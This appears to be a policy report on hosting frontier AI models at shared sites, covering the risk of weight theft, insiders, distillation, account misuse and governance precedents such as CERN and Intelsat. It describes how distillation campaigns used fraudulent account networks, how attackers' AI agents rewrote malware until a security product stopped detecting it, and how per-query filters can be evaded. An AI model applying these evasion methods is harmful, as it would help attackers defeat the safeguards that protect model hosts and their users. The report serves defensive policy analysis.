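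A filter that checks one question at a time would also miss an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts and makes harmless-looking requests through each. A program in the protected area could compare accounts, but it would have to keep records of everyone's questions, which the ministry wanted to avoid.

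## Whether fewer copies make theft less likely

Supporters of shared hosting assume that a model is safer at one well-guarded site than at ten ordinary ones, because a thief needs only one copy and ten sites offer ten chances to steal it. But attackers may try much harder at a single site, and the ten sites may be so similar that they don't offer ten separate chances.

### A simple model of theft

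Suppose a model sits at n sites, each site has a chance p of losing it in a given year, and what happens at one site has no bearing on the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The term in brackets is the chance that one site avoids theft for the year, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n sites do. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows p for any real site.

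| Arrangement | Yearly chance at each site | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Ten sites | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| One site that attracts more attacks | 5% | 5% | 23% |
| One site that attracts many more attacks | 10% | 10% | 41% |
| One site at the break-even point | 18% | 18% | 64% |
| Ten weaker sites | 5% | 40% | 92% |

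The single site remains safer until the extra attention it attracts raises its yearly risk about ninefold, to just over 18 percent. If the alternative is ten sites run by states that are bad at security, each with a 5 percent risk, the single site is safer until its own risk reaches 40 percent.

Because attackers choose where to strike, merging sites makes theft less likely only if it also reduces the number of operations or makes each one less likely to succeed. If rival intelligence services mount ten operations a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent, whether they attack ten sites once each or one site ten times. If better defences at a single site cut the chance per operation to 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds would fall to about 5 percent.

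The calculation should also include the copies that already exist. A developer that sells access worldwide may run the same weights in many data centres. With 20 such sites, each with a 2 percent yearly risk of theft, the total yearly risk is already 33 percent. Adding one shared site for foreign governments raises it to 35 percent, while adding ten national sites raises it to 45 percent. Shared hosting adds less risk, but it cannot make the weights safe while the developer keeps 20 other copies. RAND's 2024 report advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems.

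### What shared flaws and insiders do to the numbers

Real sites are not independent. Ten sites that host the same model would probably use the same chips, the same program to load the weights and much of the same code, so one flaw in that code could let an attacker into all ten at once. The think tank IFP notes that software flaws are behind a large share of data breaches and that a leading AI company can have up to billions of lines of code.

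Flaws shared by all the sites weaken the case for using only one. If half of each site's 2 percent risk comes from shared flaws, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites is about 11 percent, compared with 18 percent if the risks were independent. A shared flaw can expose all ten sites at once, but the thief gets the same model as from one site. A single site is therefore safer only if its own risk is below about 11 percent, rather than 18. If all the risk came from shared flaws, ten sites would be no more dangerous than one.

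That calculation holds each site's risk at 2 percent, which understates the risk of using ten sites. Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, says that a previously unknown flaw costs millions of dollars to develop, and that attackers may lose it once they use it, because a defender can notice and fix it. Spies therefore choose their targets carefully. A flaw that works at ten sites is a better investment, and spies can try it where defenders are least likely to notice. A single weak site also raises the overall risk considerably. If nine sites each have a 2 percent annual risk and the tenth has 15 percent, the chance of at least one theft is 29 percent a year.

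The same formula works for people. If everyone who could copy the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing so for a foreign intelligence service, the annual risk is 2 percent with a staff of 200 and nearly 6 percent with a staff of 600. Ten sites with 20 such people each have the same insider risk as one site with 200. An engineer at headquarters who can log in to every site is a shared risk, like a software flaw, while the guards and technicians at each new site add to the total.

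A host may therefore gain more from reducing the number of people with access than the number of buildings. Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that most staff at an AI company do not need to read the weights of the full frontier model, so the strictest rules would cover only small groups. For a site that only runs finished models, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a design that keeps as few people on site as possible and restricts what anyone may bring in.

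### What one site can do better

Much of the cost of security is fixed. Whether a site serves one ministry or thirty, it needs round-the-clock guards, a shielded building and a team that can recognise a foreign intelligence operation. If ten states each have $100 million a year to spend, they can pay for ten modest sites or one shared site with a budget of $1 billion. The larger budget does not guarantee better security, but it makes it possible to hire people whom no single state could attract.

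A frontier model's weights are also easier to control than its designers' ideas. IAPS, which interviewed 21 experts in computer and hardware security, points out that nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation. If the weights are kept at one site, guards can concentrate on a few cables and doors. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each group of machines that can read the weights inside a single building. Anything too large for the narrow link between buildings would have to travel on encrypted drives, so each additional site would add another delivery to guard every time the developer updates the model.

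Hosting the model at one site also makes it easier to monitor how people use it. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights inside a data centre and watch it closely, because inspectors have to know about every running copy to monitor all use. They add that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to cooperate. But users can limit the monitoring, and a ministry that insists on confidential computing may allow very little of it.

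### What one site makes worse

Critics say a single site would draw the best attackers. This argument is weaker if every site holds the same model, because a copy stolen in Lisbon is worth as much as one stolen in Virginia. It is much stronger for a facility that holds several developers' models or processes queries from many governments. One successful operation there could yield all the models and a great deal of diplomatic correspondence. A spy service that can run only a few top-priority operations a year would have good reason to use one on such a facility.

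An international staff makes vetting harder too. A full American background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers, and by some measures nearly half of the leading AI researchers come from China. A jointly run site would have to check people whose records are in a dozen countries, relying on security services that may not trust one another. Two-person rules help make up for weaker vetting. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began to require two authorised people to approve sensitive decisions, and monitored all of its staff for unusual behaviour. At a shared site, the two people could come from different states, so an intelligence service would have to recruit both.

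The F-35 programme shows how having many partners can make theft easier. Ladish recalls that China stole many of the fighter's designs by breaking into some of the programme's less secure companies and, from there, into the others. Belfield's allied partnership is modelled on the F-35 programme and would have the same weakness unless only one place held the weights and the partners had no way to access them.

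The other objection concerns continuity. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centres so that the country has spare capacity when one fails. Outages may also be long. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that China, which makes many of the generators and transformers that data centres need, would probably delay replacements after an attack on an American site. Fear of an outage can also make theft harder to stop. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that lost computing time complicates the decision to contain an intrusion. A host that suspects a spy may hesitate to switch off the only machines that thirty governments depend on.

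Two sites look like a sensible compromise. The figures here, again illustrative, are a 2 percent risk of theft at each site and a 5 percent risk of a long outage.

| Sites | At least one theft in a year | All sites out of service in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.0% | 5% |
| Two | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| Three | 5.9% | 0.01% |

The second site adds 2 percentage points of theft risk and removes nearly 5 points of outage risk. A third adds almost as much theft risk but hardly reduces outage risk any further. If the sites share software, these figures overstate the reduction in outage risk, because a bad update can stop two sites as easily as one. The two sites should update at different times and probably be in different countries.

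### A small developer's model in a shared facility

The fixed-cost argument matters most to a small developer that wants to protect its own model. Ladish guessed that a large AI company would have to spend a third of its budget to reach SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. The share could be larger for a start-up, which has to pay for a whole guard post however small its budget. If a suitable site costs $120 million a year to run (an invented figure) before anyone installs a chip, a developer with an annual budget of $30 million could not pay for it alone. Twelve such developers could share the site for $10 million each, a third of their budgets.

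Several groups are working on parts of such a facility.

- The SL5 Task Force has widened from about 40 people in May 2025 to a technical group of 100. It includes companies that rent data-centre space to many customers, which are the likeliest landlords for a shared site. Thiergart and colleagues want a frontier developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.
- The newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration* names an organisation called Intelligence Security Lab that is developing highly secure clusters of chips.
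- RAND's 2026 design could house a small developer's model once its training was finished.

None of these sites yet rents space to small developers, and no price for an SL5 site seems to be public. The nearest commercial figure is for renting chips with confidential computing. *Confidential AI*, by the industry analyst firm Creative Strategies, gives a rough working estimate of 20 to 30 percent above the ordinary price for customers in regulated industries. At that rate, a developer that spends $10 million a year on computing would pay another $2 million to $3 million for some protection from the cloud company's own staff, which is still far from SL5.

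A shared site would also have to suit tenants with different needs. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits, and they recommend a special-purpose site with fixed software, which may work only intermittently. Small developers change their models often and want to run their own software, so they would be better served by an arrangement like Brundage's joint venture, with shared guards and separate chips. This saves less than sharing everything, because each tenant's machines must be tested and approved separately.

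A small developer should also consider which other models a facility hosts. A model for a minority language might interest a few criminals but no intelligence service. If it shared a building with a frontier model, it would be in a place that the most capable intelligence services are trying to enter. They would probably ignore the smaller model, but its developer would have to follow, and help pay for, security rules meant to protect the frontier model. An SL4 facility only for small developers may suit them better, at least until their models are worth a top-priority operation.

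Even then, the developer's methods would remain in its own office. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights identifies 44 ways to attack them. RAND expects that many frontier developers may already take the precautions the report sets out for the lower security levels, but a company of ten people may not.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a host keeps every copy of the weights safe, a rival can still capture much of the model's value through distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. A rival that finds the weights too hard to steal may query the model more instead. In testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, Mahmood treated distillation and espionage as separate routes to the same technology.

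Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It later accused Alibaba of a much larger operation, first in a June letter to two American senators (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*) and again in September (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Internazionale reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation.

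| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given |
| Alibaba, June count | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | 25,000 |
| Alibaba, September count | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |

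The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They imply that the average rose from about 640,000 exchanges a day to more than 1.6 million. At the peak of nearly 3 million, each account sent about 850 questions a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

Anthropic describes how the earlier campaigns worked. The developers bought access from resellers that run networks of false accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The questions covered the abilities a rival would most like to copy, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to grade answers against criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model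 within 24 hours.

Physical limits on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens, 151 million answers contain about 151 billion tokens, or roughly 600 gigabytes of text. That is less than half the size of Kimi K3's weights, and it leaves through the channel the host must keep open for paying users. But developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so a distiller still needs a good model of its own to start from and the chips to improve it. Even then, distillation only narrows the gap with the hosted model, which stealing the weights would close at once.

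These accusations come from a company with a commercial interest in them, and the number of exchanges does not show how much ability anyone copied. The American government supports the general claim. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" (quoted in CyberScoop). The government is not neutral either, and it has not published a measurement of how good the Chinese models would have been without answers from American models. It seems safe to conclude that large-scale distillation happens and is growing, but how much of the Chinese developers' progress it explains remains uncertain.

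Hosts cannot just forbid distillation. Toner (2026) told the Senate that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics often use the technique in research. Tighter checks have not worked well so far either. ASIS International reports that a House committee found Chinese users kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after American developers tightened their controls. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American government's plan will frighten China's laboratories.

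A host that serves only governments has the advantage of knowing its customers, and it can set a daily limit for each. It loses much of that advantage when a user state puts a hosted model behind a public service, because millions of citizens' questions then arrive through one official account and a distiller could hide its own among them. According to Internazionale, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on the replies. Such questions look like ordinary use because real users asked them. The host would have to require the user state to check who its users are, or accept some distillation.

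### Misuse through accounts

Someone who only wants to use the model for a crime does not need to copy it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group that used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's methods resemble those of a Russian state service. When a security product detected its malware, the group's AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

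In another case, which is more worrying for user states, criminals broke into companies, stole their keys to AI services and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. CyberScoop reports that one breach in the same series yielded more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A thief with a valid key looks like the customer to the AI provider, so a facility that serves 50 governments depends on all of them to protect their logins. States that need shared hosting because they are bad at security will probably be bad at protecting logins too. The host could accept questions only from registered machines on a dedicated line, though that would be inconvenient for a ministry with offices all over the country.

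The host can still limit the damage more easily than after a theft of weights, because it can cancel a key as soon as it notices something wrong. Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, and it credits its safeguards, at least for the lack of cyberattacks. That is encouraging, but the models were new and few people had access to Mythos, so attackers had had little chance to misuse them.

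Public evidence about the theft of weights themselves is much thinner. According to TIME, the report that warned about Chinese components found that neither the data centres nor the AI companies were secure enough to stop a capable state from stealing a model. That finding does not show how often anyone has tried. Ladish infers that most attacks by states never come to light, based on a comparison of leaked American target lists with the intrusions that became public. A host can count fraudulent accounts, but it may not know that a spy has copied its weights, so a year with no known thefts is weak evidence that p is low.

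## Who would decide on access, permitted use and priority

The fewer places a model runs in, the more its users depend on whoever governs those places. States that share a site must agree on its rules or accept rules that someone else writes. They would have to make at least seven decisions.

1. Who may join. A member may want to keep out a neighbour it distrusts, or a state that might pass on what it learns.
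2. Which uses to bar. Members that agree about bioweapons may still disagree about police surveillance.
3. How the model refuses. One government may want it to answer a question about a disputed border, while another wants it to decline.
4. Who reads the logs. A reviewer looking for misuse may come across a ministry's negotiating position.
5. Who gets served first when there are too few chips.
6. Who may suspend a member, and how fast. A stolen login needs a response within minutes, but a late payment can wait for a meeting.
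7. What a departing member takes with it, such as its money, its records and any version of the model tuned on its data.

A founding treaty can settle some questions about access, permitted use and priority in advance. Most will come up again with every new model, so members also need a way to decide them.

### Four ways to decide

The rules of CERN, the satellite organisation Intelsat or the IAEA could serve as a model, since states have accepted each of them for decades. The alternative is to let the developer keep deciding on access, permitted use and priority, as it does now.

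| | CERN | Intelsat from 1973 | IAEA | Developer's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per state | On the board, by use, up to 40% each | One per board member, with the leading nuclear states always on the board | None for users |
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three | Simple majority | The company's managers |
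| New members | Unanimous consent | Any member of the UN's telecommunications agency | The board recommends, all members vote | The company picks its customers |
| Removing a member | Two-thirds of members | Two-thirds of the states voting | Two-thirds can suspend its rights | As the contract allows |

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), members pay according to national income but have equal votes. The council can cap any state's share of the costs, and members vote only on the programmes they join. A state loses its vote if its unpaid dues exceed two years' contributions. A state that wants to leave must wait until the end of the financial year after it gives notice, and the convention does not provide for a refund.

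That long notice would suit an AI host because it gives both sides at least a year to make other plans. Equal votes are harder to transfer, because a member of an AI host that loses a vote could lose the service its hospitals use. A CERN member that loses a vote may pay for an accelerator it did not want, but it can still read the results CERN publishes.

Intelsat gave more votes to the states that used it more. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a precedent because the United States kept control while its allies had real influence. Under the interim rules of 1964, members estimated future use from long-distance telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent from other members. If members could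 not agree within 60 days, 8.5 percent was enough for some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so Europe alone could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

The permanent rules, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), reduced American power. No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the board's votes, and all the governors but three could pass a measure regardless of how many votes they held. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to block a measure. It had accepted the prospect of losing power in 1964 because it wanted a quick agreement and expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that the United States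 may be less willing to make the same trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow. An ally should therefore be wary of accepting weak votes now in return for a promise to renegotiate them.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a tentative draft treaty. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and eight other founders 15 percent between them. Countries "in good standing" would receive 10 percent, and other states and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could decide most questions alone, because they would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the model and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

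Companies would get shares but no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. It could then pass major decisions without any other votes. The only check would be the founders' consent, which the proposal's summary includes but the draft treaty leaves out.

The IAEA's board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology for seats, so the same leading powers stay on the board, although the statute names no permanent members. The IAEA's full membership elects the other 22. No state has a veto, and in February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. A board like this seems well suited to judging whether a state has broken the rules. It is less suitable for dividing up computing capacity, because a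 state without a seat that year would have no vote on its own share.

A developer can act faster than any of these bodies and knows its model best, but it can also change the rules without asking its users. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and some other countries to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned from those countries. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes wide foreign shareholding in AI companies, within a framework that governments define, as more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat. Shareholders would get a claim on profits and perhaps some influence over management. But owning shares does not guarantee access, as Iran found when it held a stake in the Eurodif enrichment plant and received no enriched uranium from it.

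### Ten members and half the capacity they need

Suppose ten states share a site that costs $1 billion a year. Together they want 100 units of computing, but the site can supply only 50. An independent panel finds that half of the demand is for urgent uses, such as hospital services and the defence of power grids. The figures are invented, and any figure given for a group of states applies to each state in it.

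| Member | Units wanted | Share of cost | Units by payment | Units by population | Units by urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large rich state | 30 | 40% | 20 | 13 | 9 |
| Two mid-sized rich states | 15 | 18% | 9 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Three small rich states | 5 | 5% | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| One populous poor state | 16 | 6% | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Three small poor states | 3 | 1% | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

If members share the site by payment, everyone pays $20 million per unit. The large rich state gets two-thirds of what it wants, while the poor states get less than a fifth of what they want. If members share it by population, the populous poor state gets nearly everything it wants, and the small rich states do worst, paying $50 million per unit. Sharing by urgency suits small states best, because hospitals and power grids make up most of their demand.

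Which members would leave depends on what they could get elsewhere. Suppose a commercial host sells similar access for $25 million per unit. If the members share access by population, all six rich states, which provide 91 percent of the budget, can get a better price outside. If they share it by urgency, the large state and the two mid-sized ones, which provide 76 percent of the budget, have reason to leave. Sharing by payment gives no member a reason to leave over price, but the populous poor state would have to find another model for 13 of its 16 units. It might then decide to run an open-weight model for everything and save its $60 million.

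The voting rules could produce the result that breaks up the group. Seven of the ten members get more from sharing by urgency than from sharing by payment, and seven votes are enough under both CERN's rules and Intelsat's, which let all but three governors pass a decision. This provision helped small members less on Intelsat's own board, where it required about 17 of some 20 governors. Under Intelsat's rules, the three largest payers in the ten-member group would hold 76 percent of the votes but still need a fourth governor to impose sharing by payment.

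A mixed rule works better. If the members set aside 10 units for urgent needs and share the other 40 by payment, the large state gets 17.8 units at about $22.5 million each, which is still less than the commercial price. The small poor states get one unit each, twice what they would get by payment alone. The members could raise the reserve to about 18 units before the large state would save money by leaving.

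The reserve needs an honest judge because every member will call its own work urgent. The Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), East Germany's law gazette, printed a treaty that is almost certainly the founding agreement of Intersputnik, the Soviet-led rival to Intelsat. Members were to receive satellite channels according to their needs, and the organisation could lease any surplus to others. Allocating by need works while there is a surplus, but in a shortage members can gain by exaggerating their needs. An AI host could ask members to declare their urgent services before a crisis, then audit them afterwards.

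Members will also compete for the contracts to build and supply the site. Intelsat awarded its own contracts in proportion to investment, but only to firms that were competitive on price and quality. Tan and colleagues oppose permanent national quotas for contributions to their consortium, because governments tend to favour their own companies even when this makes the product worse.

### Military use

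CERN does no work for military requirements. Intelsat's treaty was less restrictive, excluding military purposes from specialised services such as navigation but not from ordinary telephone and data channels. According to Forethought, the US Defense Department had wanted to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages, and armed forces also built their own systems.

An AI host could copy this division by handling a defence ministry's translations and supply orders while the ministry's secret work runs elsewhere. But a model's military and civilian uses are harder to separate than a telephone line's, because defenders and attackers can ask the model the same questions.

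Even a developer and its own government can disagree about how frontier models may be used, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in 2026 over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. As RUSI recounts, the government designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. After the G7 summit in June, President Trump said the company was no longer a threat to national security. Other developers, including OpenAI and Google, stayed largely quiet and sought their own deals with the national-security agencies.

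The customer in this dispute was part of the government that regulates the developer, so it could do serious harm to a company that refused. A foreign defence ministry would have no such power over Anthropic, but the American government might support or oppose the ministry for its own reasons. The episode also suggests that a developer's limits on use protect other users only as long as the company is willing to accept the consequences of keeping them.

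Shared hosting adds at least one more party with its own rules. Suppose the developer forbids autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the host state forbids attacks on foreign networks, and a user state's defence ministry wants to do all three. If the developer and host each have a veto, the ministry can do none of the three, even though neither party objects to all of them. If the members can overrule the developer by a vote, the developer may refuse to supply its next model.

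The parties should agree on a list of permitted military uses, and on who can change it, before the model arrives. They also need to decide who gets priority in a war, when the host's own army may demand most of the chips, because a member with permission to use the model would still need chips to run it.

### Whether immunity would stop the host state

International organisations usually sign an agreement with their host country. CERN's convention requires one with each state that hosts a laboratory, and forbids CERN staff to take instructions from any government. A presentation by CERN (2017) lists the resulting protections, which include immunity from the courts for the organisation and its staff, premises that the authorities may not enter without permission, and the power to make internal rules.

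At an AI site, such terms would make it unlawful for the host's police to copy the weights or for a court to demand the logs. Whether they would stop an order like the June 2026 directive depends on who owns and runs the model. If an American developer kept the weights and only rented space from an international organisation, the organisation's immunity would not cover the developer. If the organisation owned the weights and employed the operators, the host government would find it much harder to enforce an order against it.

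The wording of the host's immunity would matter, especially in the United States. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the American statute on international organisations gives them only the immunity that foreign governments have. That immunity has an exception for commercial activity, which could include selling access to a model. A founding treaty could grant broader immunity, and a host based in the United States should insist on it.

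Even when an organization has strong immunity, its host state can still interfere in other ways, such as by refusing visas. In 1988 the United States refused one to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who was due to address the United Nations in New York, and the General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him. An organization hosting AI models could prepare for a similar dispute by keeping a second site abroad. CERN's council can vote by a two-thirds majority to move the organization's seat to a place where it already has another laboratory.

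A third country can also put pressure on the suppliers. After the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in 2025, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account, even though the court sits in the Netherlands. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. RUSI notes that the company has also promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. This promise is useful, but a court may rule too late to help a ministry.

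Forethought adds technical barriers because it worries that the United States might seize the project. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to a kill switch. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. These measures could make a seizure much less rewarding, provided the founders acted before someone copied the weights from a running machine. But they make the service less dependable for users. If any one of nine governments can stop the machines, a hospital depends on all nine, instead of one, to keep them running.

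### What outsiders would get

Most states would not be founders of such a project. Forethought proposes giving these states benefits if they agree not to attack members, online or otherwise, and not to train models above a set amount of computing without permission. They could buy cheap but restricted API access, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these states' sovereignty. A state that broke the conditions would lose all AI-related trade. Belfield would instead use chips as the incentive, letting only states that accept safety inspections import the best ones.

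Half of the outsiders' 10 percent stake would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project earned $100 billion a year and 190 countries qualified, a country of 10 million people would receive about $32 million, or roughly $3 per person. India would get about $900 million, or about 60 cents per person. For most poor countries, access to the model would probably be worth more than the money. But the draft reserves no computing capacity for them, so in a shortage they might be unable to buy access even though they had the right to.

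Intelsat was more generous in some respects. All users paid the same rate for the same service, and users outside the organisation could submit complaints through the board. Up to five groups of at least five small members could each have a board seat, however little they had invested. When competition later forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too because the rates were equal. Forethought counts this as one reason rich states stopped supporting the organisation, which they privatised in 2001. Their generosity had depended partly on Cold War rivalry. Competition from Chinese open-weight models might give the United States a similar motive today.

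RUSI proposes a reform that needs no new organisation. Governments and developers would publish shared criteria for what triggers a security review and what a state or company must do to count as trusted. Those refused access would have some recourse. Terms such as "trusted partner" would refer to specific permissions rather than political favour. These permissions would be limited in time and scope to what the user needs. RUSI contrasts the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to models under a published law, with the US executive order of June 2026, whose threshold is classified.

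Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed threshold could reveal to attackers what a model can do. RUSI accepts that parts of the criteria may stay classified. It also admits that standards bodies work slowly, and suggests starting with a common vocabulary and minimum rules on disclosure. It expects common rules to help developers too, since a company negotiating alone finds it harder to resist a government.

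Published criteria would help a small state that has no chips, votes or rare minerals to bargain with, even though they could not have stopped the June directive. The state could find out what it must fix to gain access, and could challenge a refusal that broke the rules. Forethought's plan needs the same protection because members could vote a country out of good standing and cut off its AI trade, and the draft treaty provides no appeal.
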